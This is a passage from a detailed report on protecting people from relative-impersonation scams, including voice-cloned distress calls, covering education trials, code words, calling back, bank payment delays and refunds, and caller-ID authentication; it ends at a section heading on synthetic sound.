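The best evidence that education changes what people do with their own money comes from postal fraud. American postal inspectors sometimes intercept payments on their way to fraudsters and return them to the senders. Researchers sent some of these victims a series of "Be a Fraud Fighter" mailings, while a control group got only their envelopes back. The inspectors then tracked for four months who posted money to a scam again. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 2,253 victims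 the mailings cut the share who did so by five percentage points. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) gives the relative reduction as 22%.

Together these figures imply that about 23% of the control group fell for another postal scam, compared with 18% of those who received the mailings. That is one fewer repeat victim for every 20 people sent the mailings, although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points. This is worthwhile for a few letters, but most of the people who would have paid again still did. The trial also can't show whether such a campaign would help someone who has never been a victim, or someone who has to decide during a phone call.

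Some extra wariness does little harm if it leads a grandmother to call her grandson back, but it could leave him stranded if the call is real and she simply hangs up. A lesson about distress calls should therefore teach people how to check a call as well as what to suspect.

### Remembering a warning during the call

Many victims already know about the type of fraud that deceives them. In a Japanese police survey that Daiku and colleagues cite, 70.7% of scam victims had known the fraudsters' methods, yet 67.4% had never considered during the contact that it might be a scam. Warnings may still help, because the 70.7% figure covers only victims. If 90% of the people who saw through such calls had also known the methods, people who knew them would have had much better odds of escaping than people who didn't.

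Daiku's team inferred that most victims forgot the warning when they needed it, and tested a version of this idea on 162 people. Some first read about an invented psychological effect, in a description which said that white letters on a black background make people gullible and warned that con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw a bottled water advertisement in white letters on black, and half had to do sums while reading it.

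Among people who could concentrate on the advertisement, the warning added 0.8 points on a seven-point scale to their suspicion that the advertiser was manipulating them, but it added only 0.1 among those doing sums. Nearly everyone who had read the warning recognised the invented effect in a list afterwards, so they still remembered the information, but the distracted readers had used it less when judging the advertiser.

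Doing sums is very different from being terrified, and nobody in this experiment stood to lose money. But the result suggests why someone could describe the grandparent scam perfectly to a friend and still fall for it the next day. Asking people whether they have heard of the fraud is therefore a poor test of a publicity campaign.

The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by a committee of American officials, researchers and company staff, found few direct tests of scam warnings. In one small study it describes, people who had received a leaflet about fake technical support were no better at resisting a staged call two weeks later. In a 2003 AARP study, however, people who had made up their own plan for getting off a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later staged pitch. Telling people to imagine a caller in a black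 ski mask did not help.

People probably remember their own plan more easily than a list of warning signs because a plan is something to do. For a distress call, it could be as short as "I'll hang up and ring Tom." Saying it aloud with Tom a few times a year would also be the reminder that Burke's participants needed.

Warnings are likely to miss people who think they don't need them. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group cites, 83% thought other people more likely than themselves to be scammed. Training also offers little to people with failing memories, and evidence from the United States and Kenya suggests that it helps people with less education or lower test scores less than others. A question from the bank at the moment of payment, or an automatic alert during the call, doesn't depend on anyone remembering their training.

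### Learning to hear a clone

Listening practice is a more direct response to voice cloning, but the results so far are discouraging. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* describes an experiment in which 30 people aged 20 to 32 judged whether 297 Mandarin sentences came from a human or an AI. They then listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 sentences. The AI voices were clones of the three human speakers, and the clones made from more recordings were better.

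For the better clones, d′, a measure of how well listeners tell two things apart, rose from 0.27 to 0.34. For a listener with no bias towards either answer, that means going from about 55% correct to 57%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the poorer clones the equivalent figures are 60% and 65%, and this gain was also not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a listener who is right 57% of the time still has little protection against a caller asking for $15,000.

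Before the training, scalp electrodes recorded no clear difference between participants' brain responses to human and cloned speech. Afterwards, the responses did differ at three points within about the first half-second. The researchers hope that better training could teach people to use these differences. However, every participant received the training, so the change might have come from just hearing hundreds more sentences.

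Training did make people more inclined to answer "AI". They may have learned from the labelled stories that two-thirds of the voices were AI. A grandmother who became more inclined to suspect AI would reject more fraudsters, but also more calls from her real grandson.

Someone who learned to recognize every cloned voice could still be fooled by a human impostor if she assumed that a caller who is clearly human must be her daughter. Listening practice helps people with poor hearing least, and it doesn't help anyone who receives a text.

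Learning to distrust a type of request avoids these problems. A person might decide never to send money in response to an unexpected call or message until she has reached the relative herself. That rule applies equally to a clone, an actor and a "Hi Mum" message, and it won't go out of date as cloning improves. But she has to remember it, and it works best when urgent requests are rare. A mother whose son often runs short of money before payday may soon tire of checking, and if she stops, an impostor's modest request will look just like one of his.

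### Code words

Relatives can check a caller's identity with a code word, which a fraudster can't copy from a recording. Arshad quotes Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommending a code known only to the two people using it. Participants in the small experiment with cloned calls between relatives and friends also wanted code words.

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, discussed these defences with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many said they had already agreed code words with their families. Participants thought shared secrets gave strong protection, but they were calm and had just discussed how the fraud works. No trial described here shows that code words reduce losses, or that a frightened person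 will remember to ask for one. We also can't infer how common code words are from 37 people in one facility.

The method has four steps, and it can fail at each of them:

1. **Agreeing.** The relatives choose a word that nobody could guess or find online, preferably face to face. A pet's name is a bad choice if the pet is on Instagram. If they agree the word in a chat, someone who later takes over one of their accounts may be able to read it.
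2. **Remembering.** Both people must recall the word, perhaps years later. A word for each pair of relatives limits the damage if one leaks, but a grandmother with six grandchildren then has six to remember. One word for the whole family is easier to remember and more likely to get out.
3. **Asking.** The person who answers must think of the word while somebody is sobbing. She must also let the caller say it. If she asks "Is it 'teapot'?", she has given it away.
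4. **Refusing.** If the caller can't give the word, she must not pay or follow instructions until she has checked in another way. The caller may claim to be too upset to remember, or a "lawyer" may take the phone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 grandparents receive a distress call that would otherwise deceive them. Thirty have agreed a code word, 20 of those remember it, ten think to ask for it, and eight refuse to help when the caller can't answer. The code word protects eight of the 100. Doubling the number of families with a code word would protect 16, and so would getting all 20 who remember the word to ask for it. Practising asking for the word may therefore be as useful as persuading more families to choose one.

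A correct code word is much stronger evidence than a wrong one. Suppose a real grandson would give the right word 80% of the time and a fraudster 1% of the time. If the grandfather starts with a 25% suspicion of fraud, a correct word lowers it to about 0.4%. In the earlier calculation from the Fraunhofer listening game, a voice that sounded real lowered the same suspicion only to 13%. A wrong word raises it to 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that the caller is his grandson and has forgotten the word. The grandfather should not pay yet, but he should also find out whether his grandson is safe.

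LaRubbio's participants wanted to use code words in "situations of uncertainty". This may be the greatest weakness of code words, because a mother who is certain she recognises her daughter has no reason to ask for one. The better the clone, the less likely she is to ask. Families could avoid this by agreeing that any urgent request for money requires the word, however genuine the caller sounds.

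Code words also don't cover most of the people a fraudster could imitate. Someone might agree one with her children, but probably not with every nephew, neighbour and old colleague. Yet people may be more likely to believe an imitation of such moderately close acquaintances. The method also does little for people with dementia or those with no relative willing to agree a word with them. LaRubbio and colleagues suggest that schools could prompt children to raise the subject with their grandparents, but this would help only grandparents who are in touch with their grandchildren.

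### Personal questions

A question about something only the real relative would know needs no preparation. When a caller claimed to be her grandson, one woman in the focus groups said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was. He hung up. But a bolder caller could have guessed a common name, and one who had seen the family's posts could have given a grandson's real name.

Florida State University's *Are seniors more vulnerable to fraud?* describes a man in his late eighties who tested a caller by asking, "Is it my grandson Fred?" He had no grandson called Fred, so when the caller said yes, he hung up. This trick can catch a fraudster who opens with "it's me", but not one who already knows the grandson's name. The man was prepared because a friend's story about a similar call had warned him.

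Good questions are hard to invent under pressure. The answer to "Where did we spend Thanksgiving?" may be on Facebook or in the messages of a stolen account, and a question with only two possible answers gives an impostor an even chance of guessing right. The real relative can also fail. A frightened 19-year-old may not remember what his grandmother gave him for his tenth birthday, and her own memory may be wrong.

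Personal questions work best for people who share many memories that were never written down and who can think quickly. They are less useful to a grandfather who rarely sees his grandson and knows little about him that isn't online. They also fail if a caller posing as a lawyer does all the talking, since he can say that the relative is in a cell and can't answer.

### Calling back

Calling back means ending the contact and reaching the supposed relative on a number the target already has. It requires no shared secret, and it can settle the matter in a minute, because the real relative can say that they are fine. It also works for friends and distant relatives, as long as the target has their numbers. Many people in LaRubbio's focus groups already checked suspicious news with their families this way.

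Calling back fails most obviously when the relative doesn't answer. Some of LaRubbio's participants expected the method to be useless then, but there are usually other people to try. One participant said she would ask the caller who else in the family knew, and then ring those people. If each of three relatives has a 50% chance of answering, the chance that at least one does is about 88%, assuming their availability is independent. Often it isn't, since all three may be at work on a weekday morning.

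A workplace number is therefore worth having. The daughters of Sharon Brightwell and Deborah Del Mastro were both at work during the frauds, and Schildhorn's family reached his son through the son's office.

The hardest part of calling back is having to wait if nobody answers. A grandson who really is in a police cell will probably come to little harm if his bail arrives two hours later, while cash handed to a courier is very hard to recover. His grandmother can also look up the police station's number herself. Someone who thinks a kidnapper is holding her daughter can't consider a delay so calmly.

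The usual excuses and demands for secrecy also make calling back harder. Del Mastro's caller kept giving her orders and asked whether anybody was with her. She called her daughter only after she had paid and found nobody at the grocery store where he had promised to release the daughter. If someone had been with her, that person could have called the daughter on another phone while Del Mastro stayed on the line. A parent who is alone with one phone has to hang up on someone threatening to hurt their child before they can check.

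Letting unknown callers leave a message avoids the confrontation. One participant in the focus groups always followed a grandson's advice that "if it's that important, they'll leave a message." Ueno and colleagues recommend that older people, especially those who are confident that nobody will scam them, avoid calls and visits from strangers. But some of LaRubbio's participants had missed urgent medical calls by doing this. The habit also doesn't help when caller ID spoofing puts a daughter's name on the screen.

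Calling back gives the least protection to people whose relatives are often out of reach, such as parents of a son at sea or a daughter travelling abroad. It also requires the right number, and a victim may already have replaced the relative's saved number with the impostor's, so it is sensible to keep a paper list beside the phone. A person who can no longer follow a sequence of steps will need somebody else to call back for them.

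### When relatives give the warning

A relative who hears about a fraud in time could stop it, but victims often reject warnings from relatives. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,082 Reddit posts and 3,933 posts from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, about scams on older people. Of the 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how the older person reacted, 68.0% described resistance or continued involvement. On Tieba, 41.9% of posts about a family confrontation described an older person who still believed in the scheme.

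These figures are weak evidence about distress calls, because romance and investment fraud account for up to three-quarters of the Reddit posts that recorded resistance. Resistance appeared in 90.7% of the romance posts and 86.3% of the investment posts, compared with 31.5% of the posts about impersonation of organisations and authorities.

The posts suggest several reasons why warnings fail. One woman told her child that even if her online friend was a fraud, he talked kindly to her. Accepting the warning would have meant losing his company. Others trusted what they could see for themselves, such as a rising balance in a fake investment account. A Chinese grandfather agreed that earlier health lectures had been scams but was sure that the latest one wasn't. Past warnings had made him distrust only the particular sellers they were about.

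In another Chinese family, relatives spent a whole day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but she changed her mind after one phone call from the great-aunt who had introduced her to the seller. People weigh a warning against what others they trust tell them, and a son who has criticised his mother's spending for years may not be the best person to give it. Wang and colleagues suggest asking a trusted doctor or an old friend to do it.

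Families can disprove relative impersonation much more easily than romance fraud, because they can often put the real grandson on the phone, which is impossible with an invented boyfriend. That may be why 65.6% of the Reddit posts about family impersonation with a recorded outcome described a fraud that someone stopped before any loss, compared with 14.4% for romance fraud. In one post, an uncle kept a supposed grandchild talking before revealing that he had never had children. The 65.6% doesn't measure how often family intervention works, because it includes cases like the uncle's, where the target needed no help, and because people who are ashamed of a loss may never post about it.

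The main difficulty for relatives is finding out about a distress call in time. A romance fraud may last for months, long enough for a daughter to notice missing money, but after a distress call a courier may collect the bail money within hours. Relatives therefore have to give most of their warnings beforehand, when the danger seems remote.

How a family words its warning may matter. Langton and DeLiema advise social workers to avoid blaming victims, be firm about the risks and explain how persuasive fraudsters can be. A grandmother who is told "You'd fall for anything" has a reason to hide the next call from her family. Her son could instead say "They could fool me too, so let's both ring back", which asks her to do no more than he does.

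Some families go further and take control of the older person's money. Of the Reddit posts in which the older person accepted the warning, 33.3% mentioned locked accounts or changed passwords, compared with 8.9% of those in which the person resisted. Relatives can do this more easily with the person's agreement, so the difference doesn't show that locking accounts changes anyone's mind. One relative who took over the accounts found that the scammer began coaching the victim on how to get them back.

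Such control would be hard to justify for a competent 75-year-old who has only answered the telephone. It may be reasonable for someone with dementia who has already paid repeatedly, though relatives often lack the legal authority to impose it without that person's consent. Family intervention also cannot help people without family or close friends, and those whose relatives live far away may get help only after the money has gone.

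## Delays, questions and refunds at banks

A bank can protect someone whose family never hears about the call. Every successful relative impersonation fraud ends with a payment, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment without knowing whether the caller was a voice clone, an actor or a real relative. Payment friction means the delays, warnings, questions and limits that a bank or shop places before a payment. It remains useful as voice clones improve, because a better clone can't disguise an unusually large sum or a new recipient.

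Banks have difficulty singling out fraudulent payments because honest ones vastly outnumber them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which a British regulator commissioned, studied authorised payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. Such fraud recently took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. Suppose a bank's software flags 60% of the fraudulent money and 0.5% of the honest money. Out of every £1 million, it would flag about £70 of fraud and £5,000 of honest payments. A bank can still show a brief warning on many payments, but it needs better evidence before it holds one for days.

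### Names and warnings on the screen

British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. The check can expose a fraudster who has hijacked a friend's WhatsApp account and asks for a loan, because the bank account isn't in the friend's name. It works less well against a "Hi Mum" message about an unpaid bill, because the mother expects to pay a stranger and the fraudster can give her the name on the account.

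The next check is usually a warning, and its effect depends heavily on its design. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) asked almost 9,000 British adults to make three payments in an imitation banking app. One request was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to refuse it and make the other two payments. Warnings that stressed the possible loss cut the share who fell for the fraud by 18%, but this effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third. A design that warned only about risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone them cut the share by 81%.

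That result probably overstates what a bank could achieve. For some participants the software never made a mistake, so a warning practically identified the fraudulent payment. A real bank's warnings would mostly appear on honest payments. The scenarios also involved a kitchen bill, a laptop and overdue tax, and no participant believed that a son was in jail. Still, a "postpone" button could help a mother who has doubts but finds it hard to refuse the caller.

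*Scam prevention*, by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, quotes National Australia Bank as saying that customers abandoned more than A$195 million of payments after alerts in six months. The alerts prevented less fraud than that, because some of those payments must have been legitimate and some customers may have paid the scammers another way.

Many people ignore warnings they see too often. In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, suggests reserving warnings for risky payments. The most useful warning against impersonation of a relative would probably be an instruction to ring the relative on a number the customer already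 has, but none of these studies tested that wording.

### Questions at the counter

Branch staff can notice when a customer is trembling or won't end a phone call, which an app can't. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff who suspect fraud call the local police. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls, 136 arrests and £58.8 million saved in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. Some of those customers might have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid later another way. The scheme also covers rogue builders and romance fraud, so its effect on distress calls alone is unknown.

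The scheme should help stop distress-call scams, because callers often want cash and few people keep thousands at home. Sharon Brightwell, for example, had to withdraw her $15,000. Action Fraud's *Bank branch staff and police team up to stop £19 million* lists courier fraud among the frauds that staff prevented, and describes the customers they helped as typically 65 or older.

A "Hi Mum" victim is much less likely to meet a clerk. In 2025, branches handled only 1% of the payments in British authorised fraud and 6% of the money, while 79% of the payments went through mobile banking. Banks have therefore extended the protocol to telephone and online banking. Surrey Police says officers sometimes visit a customer at home if the situation seems urgent.

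Training appears to help staff stop fraud. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* describes a six-month study of more than 1,800 employees at about 500 American branches. Those who had taken a one-hour online course saved customers an average of $865 per employee, compared with $70 for those who hadn't. A few large cases could account for much of that gap, and the trained employees may have differed in other ways. In 70% of the frauds that staff stopped, the culprit was a relative of the customer, so most of these cases did not involve an impostor.

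Fraudsters prepare their victims for the clerk's questions. Brightwell's caller told her not to tell the bank what the cash was for, and another victim might say she is paying for a new kitchen. A clerk who asks only about the purpose of a withdrawal will hear the prepared answer. The clerk may do better to ask whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret, or to offer to ring her family with her. But coaching doesn't always succeed. In Japan's 2018 police survey, 187 people had believed a false relative until staff at a bank or other business stopped them.

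A bank could also ring a trusted contact, someone the customer has named in advance. In a distress call, that person may be the daughter the fraudster is imitating, and she could end the fraud by answering. The bank would be making the call back that the customer was too frightened to make herself. But given the American figure of 70%, a trusted contact may also be a thief, so customers would be safer naming two people. None of the studies described here measured how much trusted contacts reduce this fraud.

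### Buying time

If questions don't settle whether a payment is fraudulent, a British bank can sometimes hold it. Banks there normally have to send a transfer by the end of the next working day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to wait up to 72 hours longer. The government's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, presents the extra time as a way to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

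A bank can delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs time to question the customer or a third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It can't wait longer than necessary. Guidance from Britain's financial conduct regulator (FCA, 2024) explains how banks should apply the law. The suspicion must rest on facts and not just speculation, according to TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation*. The bank must usually tell the customer why it is waiting, and must bear any interest and charges the delay causes.

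Waiting is especially useful against impersonation of relatives because the real relative may get in touch. A son who calls about once a day has a 12% chance of calling during a three-hour fraud, but a 95% chance of calling within 72 hours. For a son who calls once a week, the chance is about 2% in three hours and 35% in 72. A grandson who calls twice a year has less than a 2% chance of calling within 72 hours, so somebody must use the delay to reach him.

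A delay can do harm if the emergency is real, for example if a student has been robbed abroad and needs money for somewhere to sleep tonight. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely fraud is. In the earlier example, about 1.4% of the money that the software flagged was fraudulent. If a £5,000 payment has the same chance of being fraudulent, a delay that always stopped the fraud would save £70 on average, which may not justify the trouble it causes honest customers. If the customer then admits that a "lawyer" has sworn her to secrecy, the chance may exceed 50%, and the same delay would save more than £2,500 on average. In a genuine emergency, the customer need not wait three days, because the bank can release the money as soon as someone reaches the relative.

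Payment companies worry about the inconvenience. One critic in Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* argued that "jamming payment flows" conflicts with the aim of making payments instant. Frontier found that fraud controls had added friction, mainly for riskier payments and customers, but no clear sign of people using Faster Payments less.

Singapore's police can restrict a victim's accounts against their wishes. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) describes this as a last resort. Police consider, for example, whether the victim has sent money and is still in contact with the scammer. An order suspends access to accounts, cash machines and credit for 30 days, and police can renew it up to five times, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

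Police have rarely used this power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) records 12 orders by 15 February 2026, nine of them still in effect. Of the other three, two had reached the limit on extensions, and police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Ten of the 12 people asked the police for money for daily expenses, and all ten received it. Banks said that milder restrictions, such as a cap on transfers, would require major changes to their systems, and the ministry has decided not to prioritise them.

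Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force, but the police issued too few orders to explain much of the fall. The orders suit romance scams, in which a victim keeps paying for weeks, but a caller posing as a relative in distress usually has the money before the police could issue one.

Older customers have the most to gain from such controls but may also resent them most. A competent woman of 80 is entitled to give her grandson £10,000, and a bank that questions her only because of her age treats her as incapable. Some Japanese banks use a narrower rule, cutting the limit on cash-machine transfers to little or nothing for older customers who haven't made one for several years. This barely inconveniences those customers, and anyone who does need to make a transfer can go to a branch, where a clerk can ask about it. However, the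 rule doesn't protect customers if the fraudster asks for cash.

Banks could instead let customers of any age choose their own delay for large payments to new recipients. This would respect their wishes, but people who are sure nobody could fool them would be the least likely to choose one.

### Refunds in Britain

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. The rules cover domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, and the victim should normally get the money within five working days. A bank may deduct up to £100, and may refuse a customer who did not take enough care. It can do neither if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to protect themselves.

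According to Frontier, the value of fraud through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. The regulator reports a higher refund rate of 88% for the first 18 months, but this excludes claims that banks judged ineligible (PSR, 2026).

Frontier attributes the fall at least partly to the rules, because the biggest improvements came at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next, regardless of the law, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the rules. Several firms said in interviews that having to pay refunds had led them to invest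 in fraud controls, which gives Frontier's claim some extra support.

UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this, since losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025. But UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays. People often take more than a year to discover an investment fraud, so many of the 2025 claims were for payments made before the refund rules took effect. That explanation may become less convincing with time. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier. UK Finance also includes international payments, which the refund rules don't cover.

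None of UK Finance's eight categories is for fraud by people posing as relatives or friends, so it is unclear how this fraud has changed. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, which UK Finance partly credits to publicity and warnings during payment. A bank can tell customers that it will never ask them to move money to a "safe account", but it can't give them a similar rule about relatives, because children do sometimes ask their parents for help.

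Britain is still the only country that requires banks to refund victims of this kind of fraud, according to the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) names Australia as another country with a national framework. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025 and places duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Compensation depends on whether a company failed in those duties.

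EU law has long given more protection when a thief makes the payment than when the victim does. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if the customer was grossly negligent, although it may later try to recover the money from the customer (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026)). The ruling doesn't help a mother who sends money herself to someone posing as her son. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to extend refunds to people deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that doesn't cover her either.

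Ireland's regulator also wants banks to do more. The Irish Times reported on 4 December 2026, in *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams*, that over 10% of people in Ireland said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019.

### Who should bear the loss

Supporters of refunds argue that banks can protect victims better than victims can protect themselves. The receiving bank can see that an account opened last week and has already received money from five strangers, but a mother about to pay into it can't. Making that bank pay half of the refund gives it a reason to check. *The Psychology of Scams*, published by the British consumer group Which?, also objected that under the earlier voluntary scheme the banking industry was in effect "both judge and jury" in disputes over its own money.

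Banks reply that they are paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. UK Finance traces 66% of authorised fraud cases to online sources and 17% to telecoms, and wants companies in both industries to contribute. This is a reasonable argument for making messaging services or phone companies share the cost of a "Hi Mum" fraud, but it doesn't justify making the victim bear the whole loss.

The main economic objection to refunds is that people who expect one will take less care. In theory the effect could be large. The grandmother in the earlier example, who had to decide on the spot whether to pay $10,000, would pay if she thought there was more than a 20% chance that the call was genuine. If she expected to recover 88% of the money after a fraud, she would risk only $1,200, and it would make sense to pay if the chance was above 3%.

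There is little sign so far that refunds make people careless. Only 24% of British consumers knew about the refund rules in January 2025, so most could not have been relying on them. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month before the rules to 34,700 afterwards, although it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about refunds.

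The regulator points out that banks reject only about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care. This is weaker evidence, because the rate depends on what banks can prove as well as on how customers behave. Several banks told Frontier that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Similarly, banks rejected only 0.2% of claims as fraudulent, but a few suspected that such claims had increased and lacked the evidence to reject them.

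Frontier estimates that the rules also cost banks and other payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Their total refunds did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. Subtracting the extra cost from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rules also caused the whole increase in international fraud, and frauds that victims had not yet reported fell in line with the rest, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The financial costs and benefits are therefore close, though these figures leave out the distress that victims avoid and any rise in fraud that would have happened without the rules.

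Whether a victim gets a refund still depends partly on the bank. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of cases on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, while others rejected none for that reason. Abbasova and Subramanian (2026), in *The Impact of Fraud on Financial Inclusion in the UK*, found that about 30% of low-income fraud victims and nearly 40% of middle-income ones got no refund. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The consultation will consider clearer guidance on how much care customers must take.

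### Ways round the bank

If a bank questions or delays a payment, the fraudster can ask the victim to pay another way. The table shows who could intervene for each form of payment and whether Britain's refund rules would apply.

| How the victim pays | Who could intervene | Compulsory refund in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic transfer by app | Bank, through name checks, warnings and delays | Usually, up to £85,000 |
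| Domestic transfer in a branch | Bank staff as well | Usually, up to £85,000 |
| Transfer abroad | Bank | No |
| Transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange | Bank, and perhaps the exchange | No |
| Cash withdrawn for a courier | Bank staff and police | No |
| Gift cards | Shop staff | No |
| Cash or jewellery already at home | Only someone who happens to be there | No |

Some fraud has probably moved to payment routes without refunds. British losses to authorised fraud through international payments had been stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before the refund rules.

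Distress callers have less need to change their methods, since many already send couriers to collect cash. The bank can then intervene only when the victim withdraws the money, and not at all if she keeps enough cash at home. Splitting the payment also helps the fraudster. Deborah Del Mastro wired her $5,400 from several places, so each clerk may have seen only a modest transfer. Gift cards avoid the bank's questions too, because a card payment at a supermarket looks like ordinary shopping. A cashier who sees an elderly man buying £2,000 of gift cards could ask who they are for, but the man may have an answer ready.

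Forcing fraudsters off bank transfers is still worthwhile. A thief can receive a hundred transfers in a day without leaving his desk, while a courier has to travel to each house and risks arrest at the door. If stealing by bank transfer became much harder, "Hi Mum" fraudsters would probably suffer most, because many of their victims lose sums too small to justify sending a courier. The least protected would be people with large savings who can withdraw cash without much questioning, and people who already keep cash at home.

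## Detection by phones, networks and AI companies

When a courier collects jewellery or cash that was already in the house, the bank has no transaction to check, so any automatic protection has to work before or during the call. A telephone network can check whether the displayed number is false. Software can check the audio for synthetic sound or the conversation for signs of fraud. A company that sells voice cloning can try to stop its customers from copying people who haven't agreed to it. The table shows which of these checks could in principle detect three versions of relative impersonation fraud.

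| Check | Human impostor, daughter's number spoofed | Voice clone, unfamiliar number | Cloned voice note from a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Yes | No | No |
| Sound | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | Only if software can read the chat |
| Use of a cloning service | No | Yes, if the fraudster used one | Yes, if the fraudster used one |

### False numbers

American telephone companies authenticate caller ID with STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature, the caller's number and a rating of how much it knows about the caller. The company at the receiving end checks the signature with a public key. According to the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), an A rating means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B rating means it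 knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A C rating means it can't meet either standard, for example because it is passing on a call from abroad.

If a fraudster overseas displays a daughter's number, the company that brings the call into the United States should therefore rate it C. The mother's telephone company can use that rating when it decides whether to block the call or label it "Scam Likely". It can't simply block every call rated C, because the rating means only that nobody has confirmed the number. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls (automated calls) made up 7.8% of calls rated C and 1.6% of those rated A. A C is a reason for suspicion, but most calls rated C are not robocalls. These figures are also a poor guide to distress calls, because human callers often make those one at a time.

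Many calls arrive without a signature. The system works only on internet-based networks, and older equipment anywhere along the route removes the signature, as Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that 54.8% of the calls its customers received in August 2026 were signed, its highest figure so far. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

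Some ratings are also wrong. The FCC found that the phone company Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had taken its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. The B ratings may have been correct, because a company can properly give a B without checking the number.

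In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for an A rating and a ban on routing calls in order to strip out the signature. It has separately proposed giving operators of older networks two years to upgrade or adopt another form of authentication. Both proposals would make the ratings more reliable, but even a correct A doesn't show that the caller's story is true. A fraudster who claims that the police have taken the grandson's phone can call from a number he is entitled to use.

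Under Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), telephone companies in Britain should, from 15 July 2027, withhold the number on a call from abroad that shows a British mobile number, unless the call came by a route that verifies the number. Mobile operators told Ofcom that they receive about six times as many of these calls as they know to be genuine. Up to five-sixths could therefore be spoofed, although some must come from legitimate internet-based numbers that the operators can't verify.

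In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and 17% a call from a withheld one. Withholding the number should help more when a scammer spoofs a relative's number, because a mother's phone would otherwise show her daughter's name, and few mothers ignore that. The change will also affect some genuine travellers. A call over a foreign 4G or 5G network normally passes through the caller's home network, which checks it, but a daughter's call over an older network may also appear as "withheld". The change doesn't apply to WhatsApp calls.

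### Synthetic sound

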